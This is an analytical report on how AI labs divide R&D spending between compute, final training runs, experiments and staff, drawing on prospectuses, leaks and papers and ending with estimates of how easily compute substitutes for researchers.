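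That is close to the 61–68% for Anthropic, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the periods differ and both ranges come from subtraction and assumptions about other line items. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that the leading labs' R&D budgets are mostly salaries.

OpenAI spent nearly two and a half times as much on R&D in 2025 as in 2024. Booked R&D totals don't separate new methods from scaling, so the increase could have gone to either. Some of it may only reflect a rise in the value of the shares that the same researchers receive as pay.

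### MiniMax and Z.ai

The two Chinese companies are much smaller, but their prospectuses are more useful on this point because they give R&D computing costs directly. Epoch AI collected the figures, with page references, in a breakdown of company spending.

| $ million | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 53 | 27 |
| R&D compute | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 38 | 9 |
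| All staff | 48 | 72 |
| Other | 86 | 48 |
| Total expenses | 314 | 312 |

To the nearest ten cents, MiniMax spent $3.00 on R&D compute for every dollar it spent on staff, and Z.ai spent $2.50. The staff figures include stock pay. They also cover every employee, including those in sales and administration, so the ratio of R&D compute to researchers' pay must be higher. If researchers received two thirds of the pay at each company, that ratio would be about 4.4 at MiniMax and 3.8 at Z.ai.

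Z.ai's $183 million covers six months and MiniMax's $142 million covers nine, so Z.ai was spending nearly twice as much per month.

Put beside the American companies, the figures show how strongly the result depends on what one divides by.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Share of all operating costs | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | at least 35% | at least 66% |
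| OpenAI, 2025 | about $10.6–13.1 billion | about 31–38% | unknown |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | 45% | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | 59% | 95% |

Anthropic's row includes internal use that may be unrelated to developing models, and OpenAI's relies on the assumptions about Microsoft, but the general pattern is probably real. Z.ai devoted 95% of its compute to R&D mainly because it had so little serving to do, which cost it only $9 million in six months. A company with few customers will show a high R&D share whatever research it does.

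The Chinese prospectuses also do not distinguish spending on new methods from spending on scaling. Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of final training runs separately, using what the two companies had published about their models.

### Testing a leak against a filing

Before the filings, most of what outsiders knew about these budgets came from leaks. They can now check one of those leaks against Anthropic's prospectus. Epoch AI based its breakdown on December 2025 reports in The Information, a technology news site. The Information reported that Anthropic was projecting an EBITDA loss of $5.2 billion for the year on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies expenses of $9.7 billion. It also reported $4.1 billion for training models and a gross margin of 40%, which implies $2.7 billion for serving customers.

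*Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (The Korea Times) gives the actual figures for 2025, based on a draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw.

| Anthropic in 2025, $ billion | From leaks | From the prospectus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.5 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Compute | 6.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| All other costs | 2.9 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Total costs | 9.7 | 12.65 | 2.95 |

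The leak gave a good estimate of revenue and a fair one of compute spending, which it understated by about 7%. Most of the error was in non-compute costs, which were nearly twice what Epoch AI's method implied.

Differing definitions could explain most of that difference. EBITDA leaves out depreciation, but this can hardly account for much at a company that owned so little equipment. Stock pay is a more likely explanation, because companies often quote a version of EBITDA that excludes it. Anthropic's adjusted and reported operating losses differed by only about $0.3 billion in the first half of 2025, so stock pay and similar items would have to come to about $2.1 billion in the second half. That is plausible, since stock pay was $2.2 billion in the following six months.

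The timing of the costs also fits this explanation. Anthropic's non-compute costs were just under $1 billion in the first half of 2025 and, by subtraction, about $4.4 billion in the second. Salaries rarely grow that fast in six months. A large grant of shares or a charge for charitable giving could easily explain the increase, and Anthropic's adjusted results exclude both.

Some of the difference may be forecasting error. The Information described the projections as "optimistic", and Epoch AI called its own estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative. But with the year almost over and revenue off by only 2%, ordinary costs seem unlikely to have exceeded the projections by $2.4 billion. Most likely, the leak was roughly accurate but covered a narrower set of costs, though the public figures do not prove this.

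The mistake affects any estimate of how research-heavy Anthropic is. The leaked figures put training at $4.1 billion, or 42% of the company's expenses, but that amount is only 32% of the total in the prospectus. The mistake also undermines Epoch AI's comparison with the two Chinese companies, because their totals include stock pay and the total for Anthropic probably does not.

Leaked figures for serving costs also depend on whether free users are counted. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* reports earlier projections, also from The Information, that put the company's 2025 gross margin at 50% for paying users and 47% with free users included. The difference is about $140 million on forecast revenue of $4.7 billion. For 2024, the margins were minus 94% and minus 109%, respectively. If the margin covers only paying users, an analyst who subtracts serving costs from the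 total compute bill to estimate research spending will count free users' chip time as research.

Leaked financial figures are more useful for estimating how much a lab spends on compute than for estimating shares of its total cost. The best leaks, such as OpenAI's audited statement, list individual costs, so nobody has to infer them from a profit measure.

### Why Google, Meta and SpaceX reveal less

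Anthropic's accounts are informative because the company does little besides build and sell AI models. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports R&D for businesses ranging from search to self-driving cars. Meta's R&D covers social networks and headsets as well as language models, and SpaceX's includes rockets. The R&D total at any of these three could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to AI models, and their AI labs can use chips, data centres and engineers shared with the rest of the company.

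Capital spending is a poor measure of a lab's research budget, though people often use it because large technology companies publish it every quarter and much of it now goes on data centres for AI. The owner of a data centre is often not the lab that uses it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for access to its AI supercomputers. By October the contract had grown to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to Tom's Hardware. SpaceX develops models that compete with Claude, so an estimate of its own lab's budget based on its chip spending would include computing that a rival was using.

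Anthropic has agreed to buy at least $121 billion of computing from Google over several years. When Google builds a data centre and rents it to Anthropic, Google records the cost as capital spending, and Anthropic later records the rent as R&D or cost of revenue. Adding the two companies' figures therefore counts the same chips twice.

Other chips may appear in neither company's capital spending. Hindustan Times describes deals in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. The first deal raised $35 billion. A tally of spending by the well-known technology companies would miss this equipment spending.

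The labs also use a smaller share of the world's AI chips than the publicity around them suggests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the AI computing capacity in operation at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving combined, and a smaller share a year earlier. The world total was equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI's work therefore accounted for a minority of capital spending on AI, and its research for a smaller part still.

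For a lab that rents computing power, capital spending instead understates its compute spending. Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of 2026 was equal to about 5% of its compute bill.

Timing distorts the accounts further. A company pays for a data centre over the years it takes to build and uses the chips for years afterwards, so capital spending in 2026 is partly for experiments and customers in 2028 or later. Purchase commitments extend even further ahead. Anthropic had about $895 billion of them in its November filing, including leases, but Sacra reports that only $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months and that about half of the total comes after 2030. The Korea Times states that Anthropic planned to spend $518 billion on computing and infrastructure "in the coming year", but that is more than seven times what the amended filing shows as due, and it almost certainly covers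 many years of contracts.

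## Final training runs and experiments

Company accounts can show total spending on R&D compute, but not how much of it went to final training runs. Outsiders can estimate that part if they know roughly how large the released models are and how much data the company trained them on. Denain and Wu did this for MiniMax and Z.ai and compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI. Final runs made up less than a quarter of R&D compute spending at all three companies.

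### How the estimate works

Denain and Wu start the calculation from each company's total. They use $141 million for MiniMax in the four quarters to September 2025 and $216 million for Z.ai in the year to June 2025, both from the companies' prospectuses. OpenAI's total is less certain. Epoch AI estimated it from reports about documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024. These listed $3 billion for training compute and a $1 billion charge for research compute, the cost of which OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, which would make research spending $2 billion and the total $5 billion.

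Denain and Wu next match the spending to models. They assume a delay of one quarter between spending and release, because a lab pays for most of a model's development before releasing it. They compare MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025. They match OpenAI's 2024 spending to models that include GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, the video model Sora Turbo and an early version of the reasoning model o3.

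They then estimate the FLOP in each final run, including post-training, and convert it to dollars:

*cost* = *FLOP* ÷ (*peak speed* × *utilisation* × 3,600) × *price per chip-hour*

Peak speed is the number of FLOP a chip could perform per second if it were never idle. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours. The final-run share is the total cost for all the matching models divided by R&D compute spending.

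DeepSeek-V3 is not in the sample, but it is a good example because its developer, the Chinese lab DeepSeek, published how much chip time the training took. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the training required 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek used low-precision arithmetic, for which Denain and Wu assume a peak speed of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 23% utilisation, near the middle of their range for pretraining, the run would take 2.62 million chip-hours, or $5.2 million at $2 each. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.66 million chip-hours and $5.3 million for pretraining.

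The close match is partly luck. Denain and Wu consider utilisation of 15–35% and prices of $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour plausible, and across those ranges the same run could cost between $2.6 million and $12 million. They repeat the calculation 50,000 times with random values for utilisation, price and any FLOP count the company did not disclose. In each repetition, all models share the same pretraining utilisation and the same price, so errors in these do not cancel out across models.

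The cost of reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because chips spend much of the time generating answers, which uses them inefficiently. Denain and Wu give a utilisation range of 5–20% for this stage in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix. The same run would cost about three times as much at the middle of the lower range as at the middle of the higher one.

### How firm the results are

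| Company | R&D compute | Final runs | Share | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

The claim that final runs took a minority of spending is fairly safe for OpenAI. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the $480 million, and Epoch AI estimated its cost by assuming that 40,000–100,000 chips ran for 90–165 days. Combining the high ends of these ranges with the highest price gives $1.2 billion, which is only 24% of R&D compute spending. Total R&D compute spending is also uncertain. If OpenAI was spreading research costs over four years, it spent $7 billion, and the $480 million is 7% of that. If the $1 billion was one year's research spending, the $480 million is 12% of the total.

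The estimate for MiniMax is the weakest because much of it depends on the video model Hailuo 02, whose training compute the company did not disclose. Denain and Wu estimate that training it cost $18 million, with a 90% interval of $5–51 million. At the top of that interval, final runs would be close to half of MiniMax's R&D compute. Without the Hailuo models, the final-run share is 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4–23.5%. This understates the share for MiniMax's other models, since the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves its experiments in the total. If Hailuo took a third of R&D compute, about the same as its share of revenue, final runs would be 18% of the compute for the other models.

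MiniMax's total may also be too low. A separate Epoch AI breakdown of its spending lists $142 million for the last three of those four quarters alone. If the missing quarter cost $30 million, for example, its 22.6% share would fall to about 19%. Z.ai's total leaves out research on hardware it owns, so its true share is probably a little below 12.3%.

### What the rest of the money pays for

The remainder covers experiments, synthetic data, failed runs and unreleased models. Commercial labs do not publish a breakdown, but some open projects do.

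*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the Allen Institute for AI used 8.34 million chip-hours to develop its Olmo 3 models, of which final runs took 1.49 million, or 18%. This is strong evidence that such low shares are real, because it comes from the institute's own measurements and doesn't depend on guesses about prices or utilisation.

Two other open projects had much higher shares. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) measured the energy used for the institute's earlier models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models, gives the chip-hours for pretraining its 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 in *The Smol Training Playbook*.

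| Project | Final runs | Everything else | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier OLMo models | 67% | 33% | Energy |
| SmolLM3, pretraining only | 63% | 37% | Chip-hours |
| Olmo 3, excluding synthetic data | 18% | 82% | Chip-hours |

In the earlier measurements, development used half as much energy as the final runs, or a third of the total. The 2026 paper describes that earlier share as about 50%, so the change was larger than the paper suggests.

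Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger number of training stages. Their earlier models needed one main round of experiments, for pretraining, while Olmo 3 needed at least six. Development took 68.5% of the compute in pretraining. It took more than 91% in every post-training stage, because the final runs were short and the team tried many versions of each.

These development shares don't measure spending on new algorithms. A lot of the work only prepares for a larger run. Hugging Face already had a recipe that worked for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but had to check it again before training a larger one. Of the 161,280 chip-hours it used outside the main run, 29% went to debugging and a restart after an unexpected problem.

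Other work repeats a known procedure. In the first stage of post-training, Ettinger and colleagues trained the larger Olmo 3 model in four parallel runs, each with a different learning rate. The learning rate controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters, and the best value is hard to predict for a new model. A lab that stopped changing its training methods would still have to run such searches.

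Generating synthetic data can also cost as much as the final runs. For Olmo 3, this emitted 675 tonnes of carbon, compared with 647 tonnes for all the final runs. Morrison and colleagues list it separately because it ran on different chips, whereas Denain and Wu count it as part of the remainder.

Some research has a purpose other than efficiency. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026. The company did not count work that advanced safety and capability equally.

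The remainder isn't a strict upper limit on exploratory research, because a final run can also test a new architecture. By this estimate, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on something other than the final runs of released models, but how much of that paid for new ideas is unknown.

### Why shares of spending differ from shares of operations

A lab pays for a chip whether or not the chip is busy. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers debug or prepare the next test. Suppose a lab spends 10% of its compute budget on final runs, which reach 35% utilisation, and the rest on experiments, which reach 15%. The final runs account for 21% of the operations, about twice their share of the budget.

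Morrison and colleagues conclude the opposite, that development would account for an even larger share if measured in operations. This seems to be a slip, since idle chips add to the cost of experiments but not to the operations performed. Their measurements suggest that the difference was small for Olmo 3. Development took 82.2% of the chip-hours and 80.9% of the energy, so its chips drew only about 8% less power on average than those in final runs. Power is only a rough guide to how busy a chip is, but a large gap in utilisation would probably have produced a larger gap in power.

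Final runs can be inefficient as well. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, some chips generated answers and others used those answers to update the model. The chips doing the updates were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for answers. If reinforcement learning takes up more of the final run, its advantage in utilisation could shrink or reverse.

### Testing ideas at growing sizes

A lab can't afford to test every idea in a full-sized model, so it usually tries ideas in small models first and then tests the successful ones in larger models. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face ran most of its architecture trials on a model with 1 billion parameters, and each trial took eight chips about a day and a half. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, has a trillion parameters, but its developers ran some of their trials on a model with 3 billion.

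In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts a small model can safely be ruled out for a large one, while a change that helps needs further testing. Ruling out changes this way is risky for methods that only help with more compute, since a lab will reject them early. The money goes to confirming the few changes that pass the small tests, because that is expensive, while the small tests are cheap even in large numbers.

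*LinMix* (2026), a paper on choosing the mix of training texts, includes unusually complete costs:

| Parameters | Chip-hours per run | Runs | Total chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.2 | 3,072 | 700 |
| 60 million | 0.7 | 2,048 | 1,400 |
| 100 million | 1.7–2.6 | 2,048 | 4,500 |
| 1 billion | 233–272 | 34 | 8,100 |
| 4 billion | 1,700 | 10 | 17,000 |

The ten largest runs together used more than twice as much compute as the 7,168 smallest combined. A run with a billion parameters used more than 100 times as much as one with 100 million, because the larger models also trained on ten times as much text. The reported experiments, including evaluations, took about 34,000 of the project's roughly 51,000 chip-hours. Preliminary work and failed jobs took the other third.

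With this way of testing, experiments use more compute as models grow, even if a lab has no more ideas to test. For example, suppose a lab plans a final run of 10²⁵ FLOP. It tests 100 ideas at 10²² FLOP each, 20 of them at 10²³ and three at 10²⁴, for a total of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its next final run will be ten times larger, so it also tests the best two ideas at 10²⁵ FLOP. The experiments now take 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than four times as much, for the same 100 ideas. Someone who saw only the total could easily mistake this for a large increase in research.

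Labs can spend less on tests by running them only on smaller models, but this raises the risk that the results won't hold at full size. Ettinger and colleagues developed the Olmo 3 recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model. By the six-FLOP rule, training a 7-billion-parameter model takes less than a quarter of the compute needed to train the larger one on the same data. A lab about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one run has more reason to pay for a test close to full size.

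### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model, though people often mistake it for the whole. In the best-known case, DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3 had cost $5.576 million. It calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours for pretraining and post-training by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chip time is believable, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated about 2.5 million hours from the model's size and a standard rule for how much data such a model needs.

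It was a mistake to treat this amount as DeepSeek's development budget, because the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* explicitly excludes the cost of earlier research and trials of architectures, algorithms and data. DeepSeek had tested two important parts of the architecture in its previous model, DeepSeek-V2. It also trained V3 on the outputs of a reasoning model from its own R1 series. The report lists only 5,000 chip-hours for post-training, about $10,000, which cannot include the cost of developing that reasoning model. The amount also leaves out salaries.

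Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much it spent on R&D compute to produce V3. If the final run's share of that spending was similar to the shares at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the total was $25–58 million. This is only an illustration, but it shows how misleading a correct figure for the final run can be. DeepSeek may still have been much more efficient than its rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the compute used for OpenAI's o1, though it also calls many claims about R1's low cost overstated.

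The training cost of MiniMax's M1, released in June 2025, was easy to misread in the same way. Fortune (2025) reported that MiniMax spent $534,700 on computing to train the model, nearly 200 times less than estimates for GPT-4o. The company spent $141 million on R&D compute in the year around the release, about 260 times the M1 figure.

### GPT-5's smaller final run

A lab's final training runs can also get smaller while its research spending grows. Each whole-number GPT model before GPT-5 used around 100 times the training compute of the one before it. But GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Meanwhile, OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Its audited accounts point to an even higher amount for 2025.

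Until 2024, labs typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models then made extra post-training unusually valuable. Epoch AI estimates that labs using this method could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

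In principle, OpenAI could have applied the method to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken more experiments, more post-training data and more time than the company had, at a time when Anthropic was ahead in coding. If so, the final run was small partly because the research was unfinished. Anyone who judged OpenAI's research effort by the size of that run would have concluded that the company was cutting back.

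But the growth in R&D compute doesn't prove that the money went to new algorithms. The $9 billion also covered OpenAI's other models, and part of it probably paid for larger runs of reinforcement learning methods that already worked. The size of the final run is also uncertain because a larger model may have written some of GPT-5's training data, and it is unclear whether the compute used to train that model should count.

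### Do followers need fewer experiments?

Denain and Wu predicted that followers, who can copy what works, would devote a larger share of R&D compute to final runs than leaders do. MiniMax's 22.6% share fits the prediction, since OpenAI's was 9.6%. Z.ai's 12.3% is too close to OpenAI's to tell whether it fits.

MiniMax's high share depends heavily on the estimate for Hailuo, a video model. Without Hailuo, its share is similar to Z.ai's. MiniMax, too, had a good opportunity to learn from a leader. Anthropic accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, but training on those exchanges would hardly have helped with a video model.

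The open projects don't support a simple version of the prediction either. The Allen Institute for AI was a follower throughout, yet the share of its compute used for final runs fell from about two thirds to less than a fifth. The main change was that it trained its models in more stages. If this can move the share so far within one organisation, a difference of a few percentage points between companies is weak evidence of who is copying whom.

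Three companies would be too few to compare leaders with followers, even with exact figures. OpenAI's share is for 2024, when reasoning models were new, while the other two did most of their spending later. The companies also make different products, and one large release can change the result for a whole year. A better test would follow several leaders and followers over the same years and compare what each spent on experiments to reach a given level of performance. Anthropic's prospectus does not help, because Tom's Hardware could only estimate one combined amount for training, research and internal use.

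The share also leaves out part of what followers save. OpenAI spent about 40 times as much as MiniMax on R&D compute outside final runs, and about 24 times as much as Z.ai. Some of that gap may reflect experiments the followers could skip, and some may reflect only that they had less money and built less capable models. By these estimates, both followers still spent several times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs, so copying had not made experiments unnecessary.

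## Researchers and the computing they use

AI labs spend far less on the people who design experiments than on the chips that run them. MiniMax and Z.ai spent 2.5 to 3 times as much on R&D compute as on pay. Anthropic's ratio was at least 1.9 in the first half of 2026, based on the personnel costs in TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. Researchers have to test most ideas about AI models on chips to find out whether they work, so the higher spending on compute doesn't show that labs would rather buy chips than look for ideas.

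### Headcount

Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. That is a factor of 2.7 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites estimates that headcount has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year at OpenAI and 2.4 at AI labs as a group since late 2022.

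The leading labs do not say how many of these people do research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list a count of researchers and engineers by seniority among the data they would like labs to publish. Total headcount probably overstates the growth in the number of researchers. Financial Express reports that the number of customers bringing Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September, and serving that many large customers requires more salespeople, lawyers and support staff.

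The accounts don't settle the matter. The rough estimate from Anthropic's gross margin puts its R&D spending outside compute at $3.1–3.8 billion in the first half of 2026. Its whole payroll, including sales and administration, was about $3.1 billion. Unless nearly every employee was a researcher, R&D must include large costs other than compute and pay, perhaps for data.

Anthropic's R&D compute has grown faster than its staff. If headcount rose steadily between the dates for which the company disclosed it, Anthropic had an average of about 1,200 employees in the first half of 2025 and 3,200 in the first half of 2026. It spent at least $1.0 million per employee on computing for training, research and internal use in the first of those six-month periods, and at least $1.8 million in the second. If a third of employees did research, each researcher had about $11 million of computing a year by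 2026.

### Pay, documented and rumoured

Anthropic's filing gives total personnel costs but not salaries. TechRadar reports that these costs were $1.711 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $322,000 per employee. Stock pay made up about $1.1 billion of that. The remaining $0.6 billion covers salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, and comes to roughly $460,000 per employee at an annual rate. Researchers may earn a good deal more than this company-wide average.

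The value of Anthropic employees' shares is separate from what the company spends on research. On 30 June, options to buy Anthropic shares at an average price of $2.89 were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise them. Nearly all of that gain comes from the rise in the company's value, not from research spending. In April, selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sold $4.66 billion of shares at about $26 each. International Business Times UK notes that the filing does not show what any individual holds.

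According to Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*, a Vietnamese news story that cites CNN, the data company Hill.com estimated that about 600 employees held more than $100 million in shares at the listing price of $83, and 2,800 held more than $10 million. Hill.com's founder said a junior employee who joined in 2023 or 2024 had probably done better than a senior one who joined in early 2026. Shareholdings are therefore a poor guide to what a lab will pay for research skill.

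The listing will also distort comparisons over time, because spending on people will appear to surge even if Anthropic hires nobody. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, which triggered an accounting charge for share units promised to staff. *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars*, a French report on the filing, gives an estimate of $8.2 billion for that day, nearly five times the third quarter's personnel cost, and a further $24.1 billion over about two years.

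The best-known rumours date from 2025, when Meta tried to hire researchers from its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's best people signing bonuses of up to $100 million. This is a competitor's account of offers, and it doesn't show that anyone was paid that much. According to the French report, OpenAI later announced a $1.5 million bonus to keep its staff. Anthropic's filing confirms only that competition for employees is exceptionally intense and has increased considerably.

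For comparison, $100 million would rent 50 million chip-hours at $2 each, enough to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 almost 19 times. If Meta did make such offers, it valued a few people more highly than many experiments. Researchers hired from a rival also know which methods that rival has already tested, so Meta may have been paying for that knowledge rather than for new methods.

### What a small staff share means

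Suppose two teams of ten researchers work only on new methods, and each researcher costs $1 million a year. One team tests its ideas on small models. Each of Hugging Face's small architecture trials would cost roughly $600 at $2 per chip-hour. If each researcher runs 100 such trials a year, the team spends $0.6 million on computing, and pay makes up about 95% of its budget.

The other team runs the same small trials and then tests its three best ideas at 10²⁵ FLOP. At DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation, each of these tests costs about $16 million. The whole budget still goes to exploratory research, but staff pay falls to 17% of it, entirely because of the size of the tests.

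Cunningham and colleagues argue more generally that if a lab gets its research done at the lowest possible cost, each input's share of research spending equals the percentage by which research effort would rise if the lab had 1% more of that input. A lab that spends three dollars on compute for every dollar on researchers is behaving as if 1% more compute would help three times as much as 1% more researchers. Its managers may be wrong about this, and they can't adjust either input quickly. Anthropic, for example, usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. But a lab that wanted as many new methods as possible might well divide its budget this way.

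### The elasticity of substitution

How much more research a lab gets from extra chips depends on how well chips can substitute for researchers. Compute and careful thought can partly replace each other. A team with more compute can try every idea instead of choosing carefully, and a well-designed small test may make a large one unnecessary.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily compute can replace researchers. Suppose researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. The elasticity is the percentage by which a lab would then increase its compute per researcher to produce the same research at the lowest cost. If it is zero, the lab needs the two in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries. Economists call the two complements if the elasticity is below one and substitutes if it is above one.

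The elasticity also determines how cheaper chips change the split between compute and wages. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, a lab with an elasticity of 0.5 uses 1.4 times as much compute per researcher, and its compute bill falls by 29% relative to its wage bill. With an elasticity of 2, it uses four times as much compute per researcher, and its compute bill doubles relative to its wage bill.

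A standard formula shows what happens to research when compute grows and staff do not:

*R* = (½*K*ᵖ + ½*L*ᵖ)^(1/*p*), where *p* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

*R* is research output, *K* is research compute, *L* is the number of researchers and *σ* is the elasticity. *R*, *K* and *L* all start at 1. When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes √(*KL*). The equal weights of ½ are only for illustration.

| Elasticity | Research output with 2× compute | With 10× compute | With 100× compute |
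|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 |

With an elasticity of 0.1, doubling compute raises research output by 8%, and further compute doesn't help because the same researchers cannot use it. With an elasticity of 0.5, adding compute can nearly double output but no more. With an elasticity above one, adding compute can raise output without limit.

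For a single doubling, though, the bottom three rows are close together. An elasticity of 0.5 gives 33% more research, and one of 2.58 gives 47% more. Labs have expanded staff and compute together, so it is hard to tell from their growth which row they are in. The table also leaves out that researchers duplicate each other's work and that the remaining ideas get harder to find, both of which slow progress at any elasticity.

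### Whitfill and Wu's estimates

For a long time, nobody had a usable estimate of how easily researchers and compute can substitute for each other in AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as knowing of no good estimate, and as suggesting that any guess should draw on evidence from other parts of the economy, where complements are common.

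Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, then estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They wanted to know whether AI systems that replaced human researchers could keep speeding up AI progress without more chips. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Each observation required figures for headcount, research compute, wages and the price of compute. Headcounts came from the data company PitchBook and include all staff. Wages came from financial statements for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites. The price of compute was the rental cost of the chips each lab was probably using, adjusted for speed.

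They then estimated *σ* from the equation

ln(*K*/*H*) = *σ* ln(*w*/*r*) + constant

where *K* is research compute, *H* is headcount, *w* is the wage and *r* is the price of compute. Compute had become far cheaper relative to wages, and labs had responded by using so much more of it per employee that its share of spending rose. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes.

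Their other version assumes that experiments have to grow with the models. If a lab's research compute and the size of its training runs both grow tenfold, it can run no more full-sized experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced research compute with the number of experiments near the size of the lab's largest models. These experiments had become more expensive relative to wages because models had grown faster than chip prices had fallen. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and large experiments are needed in fixed proportions.

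| Data or method | Compute | Large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimates | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Adjusted using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check, which is true of the column for large experiments but not of the compute column. There, calculating prices differently changes the result from strong substitutes to weak complements, and the estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below one.

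A more serious problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute. The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They estimated each lab's research compute in every year by applying that ratio to the training compute of its known models. Wu's later work with Denain implies that OpenAI's R&D compute outside final training runs cost about nine times as much as the final runs in 2024, not a third as much.

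A constant error of this kind would not affect the result, because the equation depends only on changes. But the ratio probably changed, as it did at the Allen Institute for AI between its earlier OLMo models and Olmo 3.

The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute especially weakens the estimate for large experiments, because it means the number of large experiments a lab can run never changes in the data. The estimate therefore can't show how labs trade researchers for experiments, and mostly reflects how headcount changed with prices and model size. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that it "could be badly wrong".

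### Replies to the estimates

Whitfill and Wu see reasons to favour each version. The compute version has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for model size should not have changed the answer, and the answer changed completely. Both also worked with Cunningham and other researchers on a later paper, which calls the findings inconclusive.

Past growth rates give one objection to the idea that large experiments are the bottleneck for algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training runs have grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. At those rates, the chips can run fewer full-sized experiments each year, yet there is no clear sign that algorithmic progress has slowed. The objection is weaker for a single leading lab, whose stock of chips may have grown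 faster than the world's.

Labs may also have become better at learning from small tests. Whitfill and Wu account for this in their model with a multiplier. For example, if a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a lab can run a thousand times as many. They treat the multiplier as fixed. If it has risen, labs have had more useful experiments than the data show, and scarce chips constrain research less.

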